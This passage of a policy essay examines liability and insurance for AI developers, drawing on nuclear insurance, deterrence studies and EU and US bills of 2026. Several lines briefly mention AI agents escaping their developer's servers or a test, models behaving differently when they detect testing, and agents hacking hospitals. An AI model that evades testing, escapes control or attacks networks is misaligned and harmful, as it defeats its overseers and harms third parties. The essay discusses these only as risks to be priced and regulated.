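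Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers struggle to price individual customers. But profit shows only that premiums cover claims overall, and an insurer can make money from careless customers if it charges them enough.

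As a fallback, Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity if they rise with a company's size or the number of people using its models. This is correct, but limited. In the table, a uniform $200 million premium would stop a release that was going to earn $150 million, but it would not make the releases that went ahead any safer.

The two sides agree more on policy than on predictions. Schwarcz and Wolff's main recommendation is that regulators require standardized data on AI incidents, and Trout wants insurers to share such data. He also favors liability without fault for catastrophes, so that insurers would have less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

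### Can insurers price something that has hardly ever happened?

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' estimate right to within a factor of ten and the government's badly wrong.

The evidence is weaker than it seems. The government's figure was for core meltdowns. American commercial plants have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years, a rate between the two estimates. The insurers may still have been right about the plants of the 1970s, because the industry made many changes after the accident. But they were estimating the risk of machines that changed slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

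Trout argues that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor because a company can cheaply try to make a live model misbehave. Such tests should help insurers price the risk of ordinary failures, but they help less with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

His other main example is terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorist attacks without charging separately for them. After losing $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted the cover or stopped selling it, which stalled construction projects whose lenders required it. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well when they know they are covering them, and badly when they cover them unintentionally. He therefore suggests making insurers work through AI disaster scenarios now.

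Insurers may instead notice a risk in time and decline to cover it, as they did with pandemics, another of his case studies. American insurers began adding virus exclusions to business policies in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, most of those that sued their insurers for lost income were unsuccessful. The AI exclusions of 2026 look similar to these virus exclusions.

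### A mutual for AI developers

Since insurers who notice a catastrophic risk may exclude it, Trout wants the law to require developers to insure against it. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, with high limits and no captive insurers, to a broad one that covers everyday harm with low limits. Everyday harm is mostly insured already, and customers punish developers for it.

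Ideally, the leading developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each would pay according to how much work it did and how risky that work was. Because members would help pay for each other's disasters, each would have a reason to insist that the others be careful. If developers didn't form a mutual, Trout says, the government could require insurers to offer the cover through a joint pool.

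A mutual with only a few members would spread risk poorly. If five developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss, their combined expected loss would be $5 billion a year, or $1 billion each. But most years would bring no loss, and a bad year would require $100 billion at once. The members would also be rivals with access to details of each other's models, and the larger ones might use safety rules to keep newcomers out. Trout notes that federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily.

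### How the Price-Anderson Act insures nuclear plants

American nuclear plants already carry compulsory insurance and promise to share each other's losses. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers refused to provide enough coverage for commercial reactors. The Act originally required $60 million of private insurance, and the government would cover up to $500 million more. Industry payments replaced the government's coverage in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the Act now runs until 2065.

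| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The plant's insurer, a joint pool called American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Secondary | Operators of all large reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from roughly 95 reactors |
| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more | No fixed amount |

Operators pay the second layer in installments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so they don't have to hold the $15 billion in reserve. Together, the two layers come to about $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with a surcharge for legal costs. That total is also the cap on liability. If an accident did $100 billion of harm, victims would have a legal right to about 16% of their losses. The Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate them for the rest, but doesn't guarantee any amount.

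Nuclear operators' insurance covers whoever is legally responsible, including a company that supplied a faulty part, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a major release of radiation, operators also give up the defense that they were careful.

If five AI developers each promised $158 million, the second layer would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that easily from its $131 billion in cash, but a start-up could not. The payments would also come due at a bad time, since a disaster big enough to trigger them might lead governments to shut down the other developers' models too.

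Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear plants. CSIS objects that reactors are few, are in known locations and have one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. A defect could cause scattered losses that would be hard to identify as one event. This is a good objection to insuring every AI product failure this way. It is weaker for the disasters Trout has in mind, such as a model escaping from its developer's servers, because few companies train frontier models and the source may be obvious.

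### The state as insurer of last resort

No mutual could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. Governments would probably end up helping the victims, so there is a case for deciding in advance who pays and on what terms. The insurance executive Mike McGavick has similarly argued that the industry lacks the money to cover the worst cyberattacks without the government (Carrier Management, 2026).

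Terrorism insurance provides two models. Under a 2002 American law, the federal government pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible after a major attack, up to a program-wide limit of $100 billion. It charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re collects premiums from insurers and pays the Treasury for guaranteeing its debts.

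Free government cover keeps insurance available but adds no deterrence, because the developer pays the same however large a catastrophe it risks. Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk, for example through a fee before each large training run. He concedes that a premium for human extinction would really be a tax, since nobody would be left to collect on the policy.

A similar objection to capping liability is that it subsidizes dangerous work. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the law requires $20 billion of insurance and caps liability at that amount. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the fair premium is only $20 million. Whether that is an improvement depends on the developer's assets. A developer with $5 billion would otherwise expect to pay $5 million, so the law quadruples its bill, but it cuts the bill by 85% for a developer with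 $131 billion, which would otherwise expect to pay $131 million.

Economists disagree about the size of the nuclear subsidy because they disagree about the chance of a very bad accident. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the Price-Anderson liability cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

Congress accepted a liability cap because companies would not build reactors without one. That argument is much weaker for AI, since developers are already building frontier models without a cap. A legislature could require $20 billion of insurance and leave developers liable for everything above it. Weil would go further and have the insurance pay only after a developer had spent all its own assets. A rich developer would then have as much to lose as it does without insurance, and victims could claim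 another $20 billion.

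## Has liability made other dangerous industries safer?

Making developers or their insurers pay for harm is supposed to make them more careful. It is hard to test whether companies respond that way, because governments tend to raise liability after a bad accident, when regulators, customers and engineers are reacting to it too. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new research, called the evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive". The better studies use cases where liability changed for some companies or states but not for others.

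### When states capped damages

Many American states limit what juries can award injured patients for pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states adopted such caps. An earlier version, whose abstract Public Citizen published, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other states from the change in the five. It accounts for nationwide improvements in hospital care, but other changes in the five states at the same time could still distort the result, especially with so few states.

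Rubin and Shepherd found the opposite in a broader study, estimating that states' tort reforms between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths. Lower liability costs might make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so that people buy more of them. People might also take more care of themselves. But accidental deaths include many that no likely defendant could have prevented, so the hospital study is better evidence of how people behave when they might be sued. The result is still a warning for AI, because if liability made a good medical chatbot too expensive to offer, some people would lose advice that could have saved them.

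### Less regulation, more liability

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closest to separating the effects of liability from those of regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. When it moves a type of device, such as ventilator tubing, from the middle class to the lowest, makers no longer need FDA clearance before selling it. In the 1990s, this also meant they could no longer cite that clearance as a defense in lawsuits.

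Rogers compared these device types with similar ones that the FDA had not recently reclassified. Hospitalizations linked to the deregulated devices fell by 61–71% relative to the others, and their makers became about twice as likely to file a patent that emphasized safety. Deaths also seemed to fall, but they were already so rare that the estimate is uncertain.

Two further comparisons suggest that liability was the reason for the gains. When the FDA moved devices from the highest class to the middle one, makers kept their legal defense, and safety did not clearly change. In 2015 it deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no such defense to lose, and safety did not improve. The gains were also larger at companies with more assets. Among small companies, the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after deregulation.

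The study covers familiar, mostly low-risk products, and Rogers could adjust only 15 cases for how often doctors used the product. Rogers also estimates that moving a device to the lowest class reduced the share of reported problems that were serious only for types of device more than about 63 years old, and increased it for newer types. Liability may therefore replace regulation well when engineers already know how a product fails, but they don't yet know this about AI models.

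### Toxic spills and a company worth $32

Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. Other states required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used spill reports from those years to compare injuries under the two rules.

Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries once they accounted for which states chose to adopt it. States with bad records were more likely to do so. Before this correction, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it, and 40% more even after allowing for lasting differences between states.

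That reversal depends heavily on the model, which predicts a state's choice partly from its past spills and injuries. The method works only if past spills are unrelated to later injuries except through the law. This is doubtful because a state with many leaking plants one year will probably have many the next.

Alberini and Austin also found signs that companies had avoided the law. Under strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small factories was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large factories had no clear effect. Under negligence, a 1% increase in the number of large factories was associated with 1.73% more injuries. One explanation is that large companies facing strict liability passed their riskiest work to small ones that could not pay damages. In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two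 of its former employees. The company polluted the James River in Virginia, and the government fined it $3.8 million, which it never paid because by then it was worth $32.

It is unclear how common this was. A later version of the study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), suggests that small companies may have specialized in riskier work, but notes that their number did not necessarily grow. A company like the Kepone maker could not afford to train a frontier model. But a developer could license its model to a small company for riskier work, such as running agents that search other people's networks for weaknesses.

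Requiring companies to show that they can pay makes it harder for them to avoid paying for harm they cause. In the early 2000s, Texas made oil and gas producers provide a bond or similar guarantee for cleanup costs. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply afterwards.

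### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised shipowners' liability and required them to carry insurance. Congress passed it after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM*, the Act raised the limit on a shipowner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of vessel. For a 100,000-ton tanker, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The limit did not apply to owners guilty of gross negligence.

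Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, studied the effect of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 using spills in US waters from 1976 to 2004. They adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers and the price of oil. They estimate that the Act reduced the annual number of spills over 10,000 gallons by about 63%, before counting the effect of the double hulls it also required. The pattern before 1990 implied 26 such spills in 2004, but there were five.

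Not all of that 63% can be attributed to liability, because the estimate also includes the effect of better inspections and audits. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) lists other changes from the same period, including stricter checks by ports and by the companies that hired the tankers. Spills were already falling before 1990, and the forecast of 26 spills relies on only 15 years of data. Homan and Steiner also had no comparison group of ships that the Act didn't affect. Tanker shipping became much safer under a package of measures that included liability, but nobody can say how much liability contributed.

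### Companies that stop selling

Companies can also respond to liability by leaving a market. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies supplied materials for medical implants, which were a tiny part of their business. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and many patients sued DuPont instead. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market.

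In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents for other kinds of implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, cut back less than American ones, so a general loss of interest in implants is a less likely explanation. Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not weigh it against any injuries avoided.

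They expect the same problem in AI and robotics, where small start-ups may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose medical start-ups account for 1% of a frontier developer's revenue but half of its lawsuits. The developer might refuse to serve them, even if most of their products save lives.

Suing the maker of a medical device seems to harm innovation less than suing its suppliers. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of the kind being litigated. Their other products were unaffected, and new devices returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries. But Galasso and Luo did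 not know how many patients used each device, so reports might have fallen partly because doctors used the new devices less.

They also found that reports of device problems made litigation more likely only if the public could see them. Until 2019, the FDA kept some of these reports in an unpublished database. If AI developers keep accident reports to themselves, they may likewise escape many lawsuits.

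Weaker liability does not necessarily produce more innovation. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) describes a study in which Galasso and Luo found 14% fewer medical device patents in states that limited malpractice liability. Doctors who face fewer lawsuits may have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries.

### Bad publicity

Companies sometimes make products safer without any change in the law. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The news alarmed patients and hospitals across the country. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for controlling radiation afterward more than doubled relative to other patents for similar machines. Companies not involved in the accidents responded too.

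Customers seem to have driven much of this. Hospitals did fewer high-radiation scans but became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. However, the study measures patents rather than injuries. Manufacturers may also have expected more lawsuits after the accidents, even under the same liability rules. The study supports the research Ramakrishnan cites suggesting that bad publicity deters companies more than damages do, but it can't settle the question.

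Publicity protects customers better than it protects strangers, a distinction Trout also drew. Parents can move a child to another chatbot, but a hospital that hackers attack with an AI model is usually not a customer of the company that sells the model, so it can't protect itself by switching.

### What AI developers changed after families sued

Chatbot developers have changed their products soon after lawsuits, well before any jury ordered them to pay for a death. Character.AI announced new protections for minors in October 2024, the week Megan Garcia sued. It announced a separate model for teenagers in December, days after two Texas families sued. In November 2025 it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the Raines sued in August 2025 and introduced them the following month.

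The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but the companies also faced other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. When Character.AI restricted minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said very few people still chose it. There is also no comparison group, and an announcement of new controls is weak evidence that fewer teenagers come to harm.

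Lawsuits can also delay safety improvements. Plaintiffs may argue that a new safeguard proves the old version was unsafe, and Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. Many courts don't accept a later safeguard as evidence of carelessness, but California allows such evidence in strict product liability cases. OpenAI and Character.AI still added safeguards while being sued, perhaps because another death would have cost them more.

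### Where AI resembles these industries

The evidence for deterrence is strongest where accidents are fairly common, victims can find out who caused them, and the defendant can pay. Rogers's results suggest that deterrence also works better when engineers already understand how the product fails. The table shows how these conditions, and the effect of publicity, apply to three kinds of AI harm.

| Condition | A chatbot harms its user | A criminal uses an open-weight model | Escaped agents do $1 trillion of damage |
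|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are fairly common | Yes | Probably | No |
| Victims can trace the cause | Often, from transcripts | Rarely | Probably |
| The developer can pay | Yes, if it is large | Depends on the developer | Not in full |
| Engineers understand the failures | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
| Customers can avoid the danger | Partly | No | No |

Large chatbot developers therefore have good reason to respond to ordinary injury claims, and their product changes since 2024 are consistent with this. The main exception is harm that shows up only in statistics.

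There is much less evidence that liability prevents catastrophes. Even the tanker study counts every spill above 10,000 gallons, which is less than 0.1% of what the *Exxon Valdez* lost. Keeping a tanker off the rocks prevents both small and enormous spills, but AI developers may need different precautions for small and catastrophic harms. For example, teaching a chatbot to respond better to suicidal teenagers does nothing to stop agents from escaping during a test.

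## How would new laws change what AI developers must pay?

Legislatures can make it easier for victims of AI disasters to prove who harmed them and require developers to be able to pay, though they can't make these disasters as familiar as oil spills. The laws and bills of late 2026 do a fair amount to help victims with proof, but almost nothing to ensure that developers can pay.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

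The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. It counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. In California, the families suing OpenAI are still fighting over whether such software is a product.

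Under the directive, victims have to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and only people can claim, not companies. The shopping assistant's users could not use the directive to recover their $5 each, nor could the hospital use it to recover the $100 million that the attack on its network cost. A patient who was hurt when the network went down might have a claim.

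The biggest change is in what victims must prove. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

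Another presumption could matter more for AI. If a product is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the defect or link is likely. How much this helps depends on the country. A German judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a claim is true, so "likely" is a much lower standard. Irish courts already decide on the balance of probability, so the presumption may change little there.

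Liability is still all or nothing. In the earlier example of 100 children's suicides, if a court thought a 40% chance was enough to be "likely" and the developer could not rebut the presumption, the developer would pay for all 100 deaths, although it caused about 40.

The directive leaves developers some important defenses. One applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science when the product was on sale, though countries may remove this defense. It excuses the failures Weil worries about most, those that no known test would have caught. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which will lead to arguments about whether a company that gives away its model's weights is acting commercially. The directive doesn't apply to software that was never put on the market or into service either, so it would probably not cover agents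 that escape during a test.

The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new one has no cap. It doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, but countries may set up funds to compensate victims when a company can't pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or its European representative instead.

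### The directive that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have addressed the Raine family's difficulty in showing that more testing would have saved their son. If a victim proved that the developer was careless, the court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI's harmful output, if this was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury. Companies could also have used the directive, and so could people who had lost only money, wherever national law already allowed such claims.

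In 2025, the Commission withdrew the proposal, aiming to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over the withdrawal in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want the Commission to bring the rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". She also wants a new law to cover harm during development and testing, which would close one of the gaps in the Product Liability Directive.

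Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swede, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Since August 2026, the Act has let the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the fines don't go to victims, so the Act can't replace liability as a source of compensation. Parliament can't revive the directive by itself, because only the Commission can formally propose EU laws.

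### What Congress is considering

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show if an agent acted on its own. Courts also have not settled whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

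Several bills in Congress would change what AI developers must pay, but none has become law. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the broadest of them. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one harms them, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Developers would be liable for defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about what the product does. They would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment (Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill counts financial loss and emotional distress as harm, so it covers much more than the European directive, but it gives plaintiffs less help with proof.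 One way to prove a defective design is to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which may be difficult for an AI model.

Two narrower bills followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill would make developers and users civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack into computers (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Press accounts differ on its standard of fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for reckless design, while Stanciuc reports that they would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to ordinary negligence. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft from October 2026, would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. It is meant to help people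 harmed by an agent they never chose to use (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The standard of fault could greatly change what a developer must pay. Suppose a developer's agents break into ten hospitals in a year and do $10 million of damage to each. The developer was reckless in one case, careless in three and careful in six. It would pay $10 million if victims had to prove recklessness, $40 million if they had to prove carelessness, and $100 million under the CLAIM Act.

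The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government set safety standards and block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of three frontier AI bills now before Congress, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Harm it covers | What victims must prove |
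|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | Injury, property damage, financial loss, distress | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness or carelessness, depending on the account |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm that agents do to third parties | That the agent caused the harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unintended actions against third parties | That the model took the action |

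Published summaries of the four bills mention no cap on damages, no presumption of causation and no requirement that developers hold insurance or assets. A hospital that can't tell whose model an attacker used would still struggle to recover damages under any of them.

### State penalties that don't reach victims

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI do little for victims. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has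 since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These penalties are for a missing report or a broken promise, not for the harm that follows. If a developer failed to report an incident that later caused $1 billion of damage, a $1 million penalty would equal 0.1% of the damage, and victims would receive none of the penalty. A violation might still help victims win an ordinary lawsuit, because California courts can presume that someone was careless if they broke a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. The incident reports will help less, because California publishes only anonymous summaries and keeps the reports themselves confidential, as the FDA once did with some reports on medical devices.

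California's law on companion chatbots, which also took effect in January 2026, does compensate victims. A person injured by a violation can collect their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

Some bills would reduce what developers pay. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers disclosed how their models work (VentureBeat, *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

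An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would go further by barring lawsuits over certain "critical harms" against developers that published safety reports and were not reckless, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). These harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A careless developer that met the bill's conditions would owe $990 million for an accident that did $990 million of property damage but nothing for one that did $1 billion, so it could save money by letting the damage reach $1 billion.

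### A model bill with a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published in July, sets almost the same threshold but treats harm above it in the opposite way. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model causes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Existing law would apply below those thresholds. The bill does not cap damages, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

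Suppose an AI developer has taken all the care a court would require, but still runs a 1% chance each year that its agents will do $1.1 billion of property damage. For $5 million, it could add a safeguard that limits the damage from any accident to $990 million. Or it could run half as many agents, which would halve the risk and cost $5 million in lost profit. Courts in negligence cases seldom second-guess how many agents a developer chooses to run. The table shows the yearly figures in millions of dollars.

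| Developer's choice | Cost | Expected harm | Developer expects to pay | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Stop the damage at $990 million | 5 | 9.9 | 0 | 5 | 14.9 |
| Run half as many agents | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The developer chooses the safeguard because it would owe nothing for an accident below the threshold. The safeguard costs $5 million and prevents only $1.1 million of expected harm, so it is worse for society than changing nothing. Without the threshold, strict liability would lead the developer to run fewer agents, which is the best of the three choices.

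A legislature could remove this jump by making careful developers pay only for the part of the damage above $1 billion. But then a developer that changed nothing would expect to pay only $1 million a year, so it would have no reason to do either. A middle tier would work better, such as the one the Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed for advanced systems that weren't capable enough for strict liability. Courts would presume negligence, so the developer would have to prove it had been careful. The 2026 bill has no such tier, but the institute published it alongside a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products. If a state passed both, victims of damage below the threshold could recover by proving a defect instead of carelessness, so the jump would matter only when a model was not defective.

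The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so a developer cannot escape strict liability just because its model does harm in many small accidents. For example, a chatbot that led to 100 suicides in a year would meet the threshold for deaths, and the hundredth death would make it easier for the other 99 families to win their cases.

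Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, which the bill does not make easier. If there was a 40% chance that the chatbot was responsible for each of 300 suicides, it probably caused about 120 deaths, which is over the bill's threshold. But every family would still lose unless the court adopted proportional liability, because none could show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death.

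A developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or any version of it, causes within five years. The developer would have a weaker defense in arguing that someone else removed the safeguards, at least if it could have foreseen the removal. But victims would still have to trace the harm to that model, so developers would still benefit from leaving fewer records.

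### What the model bill does about insolvency

According to the bill's introductory findings, AI could do more harm than any victim or business customer could absorb or insure against. Yet the bill does not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or hold a minimum amount of assets. The developer in the earlier example, which has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm, would still choose the cheapest safety regime, as it did under ordinary strict liability.

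Two of the bill's provisions help indirectly. The first treats a parent company as a frontier developer if it manages a subsidiary's day-to-day AI work, which would make it harder to move risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. The second makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model jointly liable. If the $5 billion developer had built its model on one from a company with $100 billion, victims could collect $105 billion instead of $5 billion. The richer company would then have a reason to check who was using its model, or to stop sharing it, much as DuPont stopped supplying materials for implants. If the smaller developer had trained its model alone, nobody else would have to pay.

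A proposal in Lawfare would make the other frontier developers share whatever the responsible one couldn't pay. This resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance, but without a fixed limit. If one developer caused $1 trillion of harm and could pay $131 billion, four others would owe about $217 billion each. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to object if a rival was reckless. But careful companies could go bankrupt because of another company's mistake, and their combined money might still not cover the harm. A version of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers with $131 billion each could pay about 4% of that.

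### Would these laws hold back useful AI?

Opponents say more liability would slow innovation and help China. At the Senate hearing on AI agents, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. The Commission withdrew the European directive for a similar reason.

One reply is that liability depends on where a product does harm, not where its developer is based. The institute's bill covers any model that people can use in the state, so a Chinese company selling there would face the same rule as an American one. This is fair in principle, but it could be impossible to collect a judgment from a company with no American assets, especially if it gave its model away.

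Supporters of strict liability also argue that a company can afford to pay for the harm its product does if the product is worth more than that harm. An Institute for Law & AI commentary on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, makes this argument. Ramakrishnan's objection still applies, since developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring. The model bill's high threshold answers much of that objection, because a developer would not pay for every theft by someone who learned programming from its chatbot. The 12-month rule partly removes this protection. A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might save 1,000 lives a year and cause 100 deaths. The developer would be strictly liable for the deaths and get no credit for the lives saved, so it might withdraw the chatbot even though it saves far more people than it kills.

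### One federal law or fifty state laws?

Companies also object to different rules in every state. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would have left product liability to the states. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, both governments and developers face uncertainty without a clear law on managing advanced systems.

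It makes sense to treat safety standards differently from damages, because a developer can't release one model that meets two states' contradictory safety standards. But it can release the same model in two states with different damages rules and pay more in one of them, as carmakers already do.

The institute's bill would apply if the model was available in the state, even if all the harm happened elsewhere. Since frontier models are available nearly everywhere, one state's law could in effect govern a disaster anywhere in the country. A developer would probably object that the state was reaching beyond its borders, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *State Farm*. A federal statute would avoid that problem.

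The usual reply to the demand for uniformity is that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders in September not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the same view and describe their bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). An earlier Republican draft, from March 2026, would have overridden certain state AI rules while allowing states to offer greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

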